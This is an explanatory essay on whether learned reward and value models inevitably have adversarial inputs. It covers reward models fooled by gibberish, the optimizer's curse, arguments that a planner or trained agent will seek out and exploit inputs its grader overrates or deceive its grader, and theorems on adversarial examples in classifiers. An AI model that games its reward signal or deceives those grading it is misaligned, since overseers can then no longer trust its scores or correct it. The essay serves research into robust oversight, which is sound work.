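# Must every learned reward or value model have adversarial inputs?

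## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score the output of another AI system, usually a piece of text, roughly as people would score it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a top-ranked reward model score two replies to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A story by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.63, while a string of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages scored 43.75.

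Developers use these scores as a target, adjusting a language model until its answers score well. A related kind of network, the value model, predicts how good a situation will turn out to be, and planning programs use it to choose what to do next. Many arguments about AI risk rest on the premise that any model of either kind, however good its training, gives top scores to some bad inputs, and that a strong enough search will find them. If the premise is true, then pointing a powerful optimizer at a learned score is a mistake no matter how much data went into the score. The gibberish alone can't establish the premise, because it shows a flaw in one model and the premise is about every model that anyone could train.

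### How a network learns a score

Raters usually compare outputs rather than give the network a number to copy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters saw pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The researchers trained a network to predict the log odds that a summary was the better of the two "as judged by our labelers". They then trained a summarizing model to produce summaries that the network would score highly.

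The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so the model in effect predicts that raters will pick A 88% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

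Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Scores of 103 and 101 yield the same 88%, so the scale has no zero and no ceiling, and a score is "high" only relative to other answers to the same prompt. The formula converts the 13-point gap between the gibberish and GPT-5's story into odds of about half a million to one in favor of a rater choosing the gibberish.

A reward model can go badly wrong after training on sensible human choices, partly because those choices cover so few of the possible inputs. It is typically a language model with one small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number, and it produces a number for any string. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 tokens. Raters compare a tiny number of them, nearly all sensible prose. The score for any other string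 depends on how the network happens to generalize.

A value model learns from outcomes. In Go, developers can pair board positions with the results of the games they came from and train a network to predict the chance of winning from any position. A search procedure then looks ahead and favours moves that lead to positions with high predictions. Lambert describes a hybrid, the outcome reward model, which estimates at each token of a worked solution how likely the final answer is to be correct. Its training label records whether the answer was right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step still counts as correct. Process reward models address this problem by scoring each step separately.

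### Wrong by what standard

For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, an adversarial input is one that somebody chose because the classifier gets it wrong. For a reward or value model, it is an input that the model scores far higher than it should, which requires a standard for the correct score. In Go, the rules provide that standard, since a position is either a win with best play or it isn't. For text, the standard could be what the raters would say or what the designers wanted the model to learn, and these can differ.

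Suppose a flattering but shallow essay deserves a 2 by the intended standard. Raters fall for the flattery and would give it a 5, and the reward model gives it a 6 on the same scale. The model therefore overrates the essay by 4 points. Three of those points are rater error, the difference between the raters' score and the intended standard. The other point is imitation error, the difference between the model's score and the raters'. A model that copied the raters perfectly would have no imitation error but would still overrate the essay by 3 points.

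Zhang and colleagues make much the same distinction between their gibberish and earlier failures. They point out that a long or flattering answer can seem more helpful even to a careful reader, whereas anyone can recognize gibberish. Their result is therefore close to pure imitation error. If the raters' judgment were the standard, a perfect imitator would have no adversarial inputs by definition, and the premise would be false in principle, even if it were true in practice. Safety arguments need the intended standard, because it is still a problem if an AI system learns to fool both the model and the raters. Whether a reward model can become as hard to fool as its own raters is a separate and more modest question.

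### Three claims in one premise

The premise combines three claims that need different evidence. The existence claim is that some input the model scores among the best is bad by the intended standard. The nearness claim is that most ordinary inputs have an adversarial input within a small distance, such as a few changed words or a faint change to an image's pixels. The search claim is that a feasible search finds an adversarial input.

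The claim is stronger than saying that every learned model makes some error, which nearly everyone would grant. An error matters for the premise only if it raises a bad input's score, and for the existence claim only if it raises that input to the top. Suppose a model ranks a hundred answers perfectly except that it swaps the two worst. Anyone who picks its top answer still gets the best one. A model that undervalues a good poem also makes an error, but the only harm is that someone using it may miss that poem.

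An adversarial input can exist without being near ordinary answers. For example, a reward model might score every text exactly as its designers wished, except for one string of 2,048 random tokens, to which it gives the highest score of all. The existence claim is true of this model, but nearness fails because hardly any ordinary answer is within a few words of that string. The search claim also fails if the scores of other strings don't indicate where to look, because an attacker would have to try more than 10^10,000 candidates.

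*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses cryptography to construct a case where adversarial inputs exist near ordinary ones but are infeasible to find. The construction starts with any classifier that small changes to the input can fool. Each input gets a short digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier gives the original classifier's label if the signature matches the input, and otherwise refuses to give a label.

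An attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat this construction by finding a nearby input that fools the old classifier, then trying every possible signature until one is valid. Because the signature is short, the whole change stays small. An attacker limited to polynomial time (roughly, time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the input) can't do the second step, since producing a valid signature without the key would break a standard cryptographic assumption. The full construction uses a fresh pair of keys for each example and stores the checking key in an error-correcting code, so that a small change can't replace it with the attacker's own key. Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier must always answer. Its error rate is almost zero against the limited attacker and about one half, no better than a coin toss, against the unlimited one.

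This classifier is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar works for real tasks such as recognizing images. They also prove that such a gap between the two attackers can exist only if there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but typically infeasible to find. In other settings there is no such gap. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) that a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial inputs by changing on the order of the square root of n of an input's n coordinates, if the coordinates vary independently of one another and the classifier has some constant rate of error to begin with. For n = 10,000, that is some multiple of 100 coordinates. The words of a sentence are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to text.

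Search can also succeed where nearness is in doubt, as with the gibberish. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 on the same reward model, so Zhang and colleagues could not have found their high scorers by luck. They had to search for them, and what they found resembles no ordinary answer. The result supports the existence and search claims for that model but does not test the nearness claim. Conversely, a bad text one word away from a good one may score far too high for its quality and still rank well below the best answers.

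### Three definitions for classifiers

Most of the mathematics on this subject concerns classifiers and inputs that are close together, and researchers have used the term "adversarial example" in different senses. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguished these senses in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. An attacker changes an input x into a close input x′, and the definitions differ on when the attack counts as a success.

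An attack that changes an input x to x′ succeeds under the prediction-change definition if the classifier labels x and x′ differently. It succeeds under the error-region definition if the classifier labels x′ incorrectly. It succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition if the classifier's label for x′ differs from the correct label of the original x.

If someone adds ink to a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, a classifier that called it a 3 before and calls it an 8 now is right both times. This is not a successful attack under the error-region definition, but it is under the other two. All three definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and small changes never alter the correct answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which restates the same three definitions, notes that these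 conditions nearly hold for accurate image classifiers and very small changes.

When those conditions don't hold, the definitions can differ a lot. Diochnos and colleagues studied very simple rules on strings of bits, which answer yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker needs at most 6 flips to reach an input where the learned rule is wrong.

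The choice of definition also determines what a proof can show about a perfect classifier. A classifier that is always correct has an empty error region, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial inputs at any distance. A theorem that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable must therefore use the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition. The error-region definition is the natural one for reward models because it compares the model's score for an input with the correct score for that same input. This matters for text, where a small change often alters the correct score. Adding "not" to a sentence of medical advice may make a good answer dangerous, in which case the reward model's score should drop sharply.

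Diochnos and colleagues caution that all three definitions require only that a close x′ exist, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible.

### Who holds the premise, and how strongly

The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes one of the strongest forms of the claim in the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" and considers any approach that aims to align an agent to a robust grading scheme doomed. A grader here is anything that scores an agent's plans, such as a reward model, a formula, or a panel of people with a long time to think.

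On this view, the difficulty would be just as great for making diamonds, petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe as for complex human values, as long as a superintelligent planner is looking for the plan with the highest grade. Even tic-tac-toe is included because the grader grades plans for acting in the world, and some of those plans work by deceiving whoever or whatever does the grading. If the grader only had to grade boards, a lookup table could grade every one correctly, because there are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill a board with noughts, crosses and blanks. A network that had learned the whole table would have no adversarial inputs, so the premise can't be literally true of every learned model. It needs a space of inputs too large for training to cover.

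The argument rests on an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. If a grader's errors are random and an agent picks the plan with the highest grade, the agent tends to pick a plan that the grader has overrated. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-graded of ten plans then has an expected error of about +1.5, compared with about +3.2 for a thousand plans and +4.9 for a million. This growth is slow. The worry is about graders whose errors are rare and enormous, because a wide enough search eventually finds one.

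Turner responds by rejecting designs in which the agent exists to maximize a grade. An agent that cares only about how many diamonds a clever judge would predict doesn't care about diamonds. In an analogy from the same line of argument, a mother can raise her son to care either about working hard or about whatever she would rate as working hard. While he is young, the two look alike. Once he is much cleverer than she is, he will study her weak points if he cares about her ratings, but he has no reason to if he cares about the work. So the danger comes from designing an agent to optimize the grader's output, and robust grading is "unnecessary" for an agent that never tries to fool its own values.

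The research organization FAR AI holds a milder version of the claim in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many proposals for aligning AI use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. For the popular proposals, FAR AI subjectively rated how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper. Many ratings were high, and none was zero. FAR AI worried most about flaws in the helper because they can undermine the main system's alignment, whereas an aligned main system that outsiders can fool need not be dangerous.

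When an AI system plans using a learned value model, the planner is the adversary. It searches for actions that lead to the highest predicted value, so it will head for the states that the model overrates most, with no malice required. This was the reply on an alignment research forum to a participant who asked who the adversary is supposed to be. The participant argued that a public chatbot has users who try to break it, but an AI system working on its own has no such enemy, and that if the system is trying to defeat its own safety properties, somebody has already made a serious mistake in building it.

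Another participant replied that the existence of such inputs doesn't show that an agent will seek them. In this view, an agent that has learned to want diamonds plans how to get diamonds, not how to maximize its value model's output, and training never rewarded it for looking for errors in its own concept of a diamond. The other side still disagreed, and argued that a capable agent compares many plans, so making an easily made fake will look like an excellent plan if the value model can't tell the fake from a diamond. Both agreed that a program that evaluates every possible future by a score needs a scoring function without adversarial inputs, but they disagreed about whether competent AI systems will work that way.

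Both of them assumed that learned reward or value models score some bad inputs near the top. That assumption has to be examined first, because if it is false, it matters little which designs would search for such inputs. It is also open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known writers, have disagreed about whether this weakness fades as models improve.

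## 2013 to 2023: networks fooled by small changes, and the first explanations

The weakness that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about was first found in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly. They then searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would make AlexNet label it an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photo. People could hardly see the difference. The search succeeded on every image the team tried, for every network they studied.

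The search resembles training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. Training computes how a network's error depends on its weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. The attacker computes how the output depends on the pixels and adjusts them until the network gives the wrong label, with a penalty for larger changes to the image.

The result was surprising because these networks did so well on new images. Researchers had assumed that a network able to recognize an unfamiliar photograph would at least give the same answer for two photographs that look identical. The networks also handled random noise much better than targeted changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. A targeted change about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

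The same images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained a network on each half. Images altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The rates were higher between two networks of different designs that had shared a training set, at 26% for the original changes and 98% for the larger ones.

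The transfer of adversarial images between networks is evidence against the explanation that each network had overfitted, picking up accidental quirks of its own training run. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares an overfitted network to a hastily written program that passes its tests, and points out that several such programs, written separately, would be unlikely to share the same bug. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial images are very rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. They did not explain why training would produce a function like that.

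### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a much simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most e. The most effective attack raises each input that has a positive weight by e and lowers each input that has a negative weight by e. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

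$$e\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and e = 0.01, each input contributes 0.001, and together they lower the score by 1. If any score above zero counts as a cat, an image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03, which is why random noise does so little damage. The shift grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each change stays the same, so with 100,000 inputs it would be 100.

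Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attacker should be able to skip a long search, calculate the slope once at the original image, and take one step of size e in every pixel. They tried this on a network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits. With e = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy for people to read, the network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also showed that a step of 0.007 could change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave a photograph.

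The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. Networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one network also fools the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave two simpler classifiers images that had fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored point. The researchers concluded that linearity explains much, but not all, of the transfer.

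Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. The shift in the score does grow with the number of inputs, but the ordinary score may grow just as fast, in which case larger images don't make a classifier easier to fool. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 pixels, then 200 × 200. The larger images had more than 50 times as many inputs, but an attacker needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

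They also built a task where a linear classifier has no adversarial images. The right half of each picture is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is always random noise. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. To fool it, an attacker has to turn the black half white, which makes the picture a member of the other class. So linearity alone can't be sufficient to produce adversarial images.

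Deep networks seem to get easier to fool as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes and attacked many kinds of network at each size. The change an attack needed to reach a given success rate fell steadily as the resolution rose. They did not determine whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

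### A boundary tilted toward the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill very little of the space of possible images, varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary has to cross the region of real images in the right place, but the data barely constrain its angle. A boundary tilted until it is nearly parallel to the data still sorts real images correctly while passing very close to all of them.

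Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second stays within about 0.001 of zero for both. A classifier that uses only the first input makes no mistakes, and an attacker must lower a cat's first input by 1 to reach the boundary. A second classifier adds the first input to 100 times the second. On real data the added term is usually about 0.1 or less, so this classifier also makes practically no mistakes. But an attacker can turn a cat into a dog by lowering the second input by just over 0.01. The training data doesn't distinguish the two classifiers. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

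Whether training produces such a tilt depends on the method. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights kept the boundary from tilting, while a weak one let the classifier use low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set. For deep networks, the explanation was mostly intuitive. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

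### Networks with random weights

The dispute over linearity depends partly on how fast the ordinary score grows with the number of inputs. In the earlier example, the weights have size 0.1, and we now assume that every input is +1 or −1. If training has aligned the weights with the images, the contributions to the score add up, and Tanay and Griffin's objection holds. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most contributions cancel. The score is then about 3 for 1,000 inputs and about 32 for 100,000, while the attacker's shift at e = 0.01 grows from 1 to 100. Networks with random weights are in this second situation, and theorists could prove that small changes are enough to fool them.

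Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They assumed weights drawn at random from a bell curve and a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x, a change of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its number of coordinates. An attacker can find the change by following the slope of the output. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so the change is about 1/388 of the image's length, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

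This theorem places no condition on the inputs. The 2018 proofs that any classifier can be fooled depend on how the inputs are spread out, whereas here the weakness comes from the network and is present even if another classifier would be robust. Daniely and Schacham argue that cases where a robust classifier exists matter most, since people do the same tasks without being fooled in this way. They also ran a small test on trained networks that sorted digits into odd and even. Treated as vectors, the images had length 28, and for most of them a change of a few units was enough to fool the network.

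*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one small step can flip the sign of a network's score. For ReLU units, the proof assumes two layers, random weights, and somewhat more neurons than input dimensions, though not exponentially many. For an input of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, the score and its slope are both typically about 1 in size, and the slope hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of length about 1 along the slope is therefore enough to flip the sign. With 10,000 dimensions, the input has length 100, so the step is about 1% of that length.

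Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported contrary evidence from trained networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and the paper counted the regions along different paths. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and a path in the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsified the linear account. The result does refute the version in which both images share a region. But a count of boundaries doesn't measure how sharply the slope changes at each one, and Bubeck and colleagues' proof only needs the total change to be small.

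Later work removed the limits on width. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the results to convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time of the original discovery. They prove that if most coordinates of the input are not close to zero, one step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the output with probability at least 0.95. They assume random weights, a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and smooth units, which excludes the standard ReLU.

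### Training that settles on a fragile network

Trained networks aren't random, so these theorems can't explain why they are fragile. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies this question for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes m training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another, which limits how many there can be. It also assumes that training uses a standard classification penalty and proceeds in infinitely small steps until the network fits every example. Under these assumptions, some network fits the data and keeps its labels for the training examples under every change smaller than a fixed fraction of √d. But training leads to a network where a change of order √(d/m) flips the label of every training example.

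This happens because this kind of training favors small weights. Vardi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple dataset. For d = 10,000, it has 10,000 training examples, each with the value 100 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks each have one neuron per example, and add or subtract each neuron's output according to its example's label.

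In the robust network, a neuron stays off until its coordinate passes 50, and no change shorter than 50 can flip a label. The fragile network has no thresholds, which lets it fit the same data with weights half as large. But a change of length 2.8 can flip its label for a +1 example, by raising each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the −1 examples by 0.04. The neuron for each of those coordinates then subtracts 0.0004, for a total of 2, and the output falls from 1 to −1. This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues described, and the robust network avoids this effect by using larger weights and thresholds to block small signals.

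The adversarial change in the theorem is the sum of the positive training examples minus the sum of the negative ones, scaled down. It depends only on the training data, so the same change works on every example and on every network that the training could reach. In experiments on artificial data, Vardi and colleagues found that it still worked on at least 92% of the examples when there were far more examples than the theorem allows. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

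Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples and larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, whose centers have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and the training set is large enough to include every cluster. They prove that the trained network labels almost all new examples correctly, and that a change of order √(d/k) flips almost all of those labels. An equally accurate network exists that resists changes up to √d/8. The gap appears only when there are many clusters. The harmful direction depends on the cluster centers, not the particular sample, so networks trained on separate halves of the data would share it, as in the 2013 experiment.

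In both settings, usual architectures and training provably produce fragile networks, even though robust ones provably exist. These results therefore don't show that every learnable function is fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues had made a similar point in 2014: a large enough network with a hidden layer can approximate a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. When they trained a network on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones, its error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later researchers fooled such networks with multi-step attacks, then obtained better robustness by training on those. Vardi and Frei could write down their robust networks because they knew exactly where the examples or clusters were, which nobody knows for photographs, let alone for human preferences.

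### What carries over to a reward score

The final layer of a typical reward model multiplies each number in the model's last internal state by a weight and adds up the results, so the linear account is exact for this one layer. If the state has 4,000 numbers and the weights average 0.01 in size, shifting each number by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by 2 in total. If two answers had scored equally before one was altered this way, the model would predict that raters prefer the altered one 88% of the time.

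Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that linear models give more extreme outputs far from the training data. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence to 98% of the images, while an RBF network never did. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's story partly fits this pattern, but random tokens scored badly on the same reward model. Distance from ordinary text therefore isn't enough, and the internal state also has to move in a direction that raises the score.

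However, an attacker can't set that internal state directly. The attacker chooses words, and the many nonlinear layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turn them into the state. The final layer can't learn to resist harmful states by itself, so the model is protected only if the earlier layers never produce such states from bad text. These theorems don't settle whether the earlier layers produce them, because the theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks, whose inputs an attacker can change by any small amount, while text changes only in whole tokens.

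The results on training are closer to the case of reward models in one respect, because reward models are trained with the logistic loss that Vardi and Frei studied, applied to the difference between two scores. A similar preference for small weights is therefore plausible. But nobody has proved it for a deep transformer that starts as a language model and then learns from human comparisons, and developers don't normally continue that training to the limit the theorems assume.

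Flipping a label is also different from topping a ranking. The theorems bound the distance to the nearest label flip, which is relevant to the nearness claim, but they don't quantify how high a bad text can score.

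## 2018: proofs that any classifier can be fooled

The results on random weights and on training concern particular kinds of network, so some other classifier might still resist small changes. In 2018 several groups published proofs that cover every classifier. The proofs treat a classifier only as a way of dividing the space of inputs into regions, regardless of how it works. They show that nearly every input lies close to a border between regions or to a misclassified input, provided the space has many dimensions and the data meet certain assumptions.

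### How a set grows to fill a space

The distance between two records of 10,000 fair coin tosses can be defined as the number of tosses on which they differ. About half of all possible records have at most 5,000 heads. Enlarging this set to include every record within a distance of 200 adds all those with 5,001 to 5,200 heads, because turning up to 200 of their heads into tails brings them down to 5,000. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so the records still excluded are more than four standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 in 30,000 records is that extreme. Changing at most 2% of the tosses is therefore enough to get from almost any record into a set that contained only half of them. With 100 tosses, the same coverage would require changing up to about 20% of them.

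Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and they describe it with a concentration function:

$$\alpha(e) = \text{the largest value of } 1 - \mu(A_e) \text{ over all sets } A \text{ with } \mu(A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here μ(A) is the probability that a random point falls in A, and A_e is the set A enlarged by a distance e. If a set contains half the space, α(e) is the largest share of the space that can remain outside it after it is enlarged by e. The definition covers sets of every shape, so the proofs can cover every classifier. For the coin tosses, α(200) is about 0.00003, because no set containing half the space grows more slowly than the set of records with few heads.

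On the surface of a sphere, the slowest-growing set of this size is a half-sphere. On an ordinary ball of radius 1, extending a half-sphere by 0.1 past the equator raises its share of the surface from 50% to about 55%. In 1,000 dimensions, the same extension raises it to more than 99.5%, because almost all of the surface lies close to the equator.

### Images in a cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied this geometry to images. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The paper's theorem assumes that the probability density of a class of images, such as cats, never exceeds a limit U anywhere in the cube. If cat images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1. If they occupied only a tenth of the volume, U would be at least 10.

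This theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which a cat image has an adversarial example if some point within distance e of it gets a label other than "cat".

The proof assumes that the region labelled "cat" fills at most half of the cube, which can fail for only one class. Everything outside that region then fills at least half. Enlarge this outside set by e, and by a concentration result for the cube it leaves out at most exp(−πe²)/(2πe) of the volume, where exp is the exponential function. The points it leaves out are the safe ones, which the classifier labels "cat" along with everything within e of them. Since the density of cats is at most U, a random cat image lands among the safe points with a probability of at most U times their volume. The chance that the classifier gets a cat image wrong, or that the image has an adversarial example within e, is therefore at least

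$$1 - U\,\frac{\exp(-\pi e^2)}{2\pi e}$$

The theorem as printed has −2πe² in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the paper's own proof.

At e = 1, exp(−π) is 0.0432, and dividing by 2π gives 0.0069. With U = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in this calculation, but a change of length 1 is relatively smaller in images with more pixels. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two such images of random noise are typically about 158 apart. A change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

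The result depends heavily on U. At e = 1 the bound becomes empty once U exceeds about 145, as it does when the class fits into less than 1/145 of the cube. A class can easily be that compact in many dimensions. Suppose images have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in color) and every value in one class stays below 0.5. U is then at least 2^3072, and the bound stays empty until e reaches about 26, nearly half the cube's longest diagonal. Shafahi and colleagues list an exponentially large U as a way to escape the theorem, and later researchers measured how compact real image classes are.

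More pixels don't necessarily make a task more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block. They proved that the smallest distance sufficient to fool every classifier is exactly twice as large for the enlarged images. The images' lengths as vectors also double, so the relative change stays the same. In the theorem, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

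### What the theorem means for a perfect classifier

The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. Suppose one class contains all images whose top-left pixel is darker than 0.5 and the other contains the rest. A classifier that checks this pixel is always right. Each class fills half of the cube, so U = 2, and at e = 1 the theorem guarantees an adversarial example for at least 98.6% of images. In fact every image has one, because changing the top-left pixel by a little over 0.5 is always enough. But the changed image belongs to the other class, so none of these examples counts under the error-region definition. For a perfect classifier, the theorem shows that the true classes lie close together, and a person who sorted the images correctly would change their answer at the same points.

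The example also shows that vulnerability depends heavily on how distance is measured. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel, but each by at most 0.03. Then only about 6% of images are vulnerable, those whose top-left pixel is within 0.03 of the border, and changing the other pixels doesn't help. Shafahi and colleagues found their bound weak for this kind of limit, and noted that some sets do grow almost as slowly as the bound allows, so no proof could improve it much.

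Their bound is much stronger when the limit is on the number of changed values. If an attacker may change k of the n values by any amount, the chance of an error or an adversarial example is at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For U = 1, that chance is at least 99.7% when the attacker may change 1,000 of an image's 150,528 values.

The theorem also need not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", because its labelled regions may fill very little of the cube. But an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed, because every task has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's powers and how distance is measured.

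### Images from a smooth generator

Images that fill almost none of the cube can still be concentrated if a smooth process produces them. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a generator turns a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. Many image-generating networks of the time worked this way. For the simplest version of the theorem, they also assumed that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, for some constant L.

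They used the prediction-change definition, in which correct labels play no part, so the classifier need not make any errors. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the share of images with a differently labelled neighbor within distance r is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

At r = 2L this is about 83%. The classifier's labels divide up the space of lists as well as the space of images. Lists of random numbers are concentrated, so nearly every list lies near a border, and smoothness ensures that a small change to a list makes only a small change to its image. If L is 1 and images are typically as long as their lists, a change of 2L is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000.

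The generator can also produce the changed image, so the change may turn a real cat into a real dog. The proof applies to people too, so it can't establish that machines are more fragile than people. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that if small changes can't fool human vision, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that altered images can transfer between networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of generated images, and neither gives any one label to more than 49% of them. Then for at least 81% of images, a single change no longer than 2L alters both classifiers' labels. The two networks must agree on nearly all unaltered images, but their weights need not be similar.

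"Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier" compares its theorem with trained networks, using a generator with d = 100 that imitates CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. From the theorem, it estimates that changing an image by 10% of its length as a vector is enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of images. Two ordinary networks were fooled on the same share of images by a change of only about 0.02%, and a network with adversarial training by 0.2%. These changes are 50 to 500 times smaller than the bound, so most of the networks' fragility must have some other explanation, unless the bound is very loose.

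### Starting from a set of errors

A theorem under the error-region definition has to assume that the classifier already makes some errors. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if the data are concentrated, even a small constant error rate puts almost every input close to an error.

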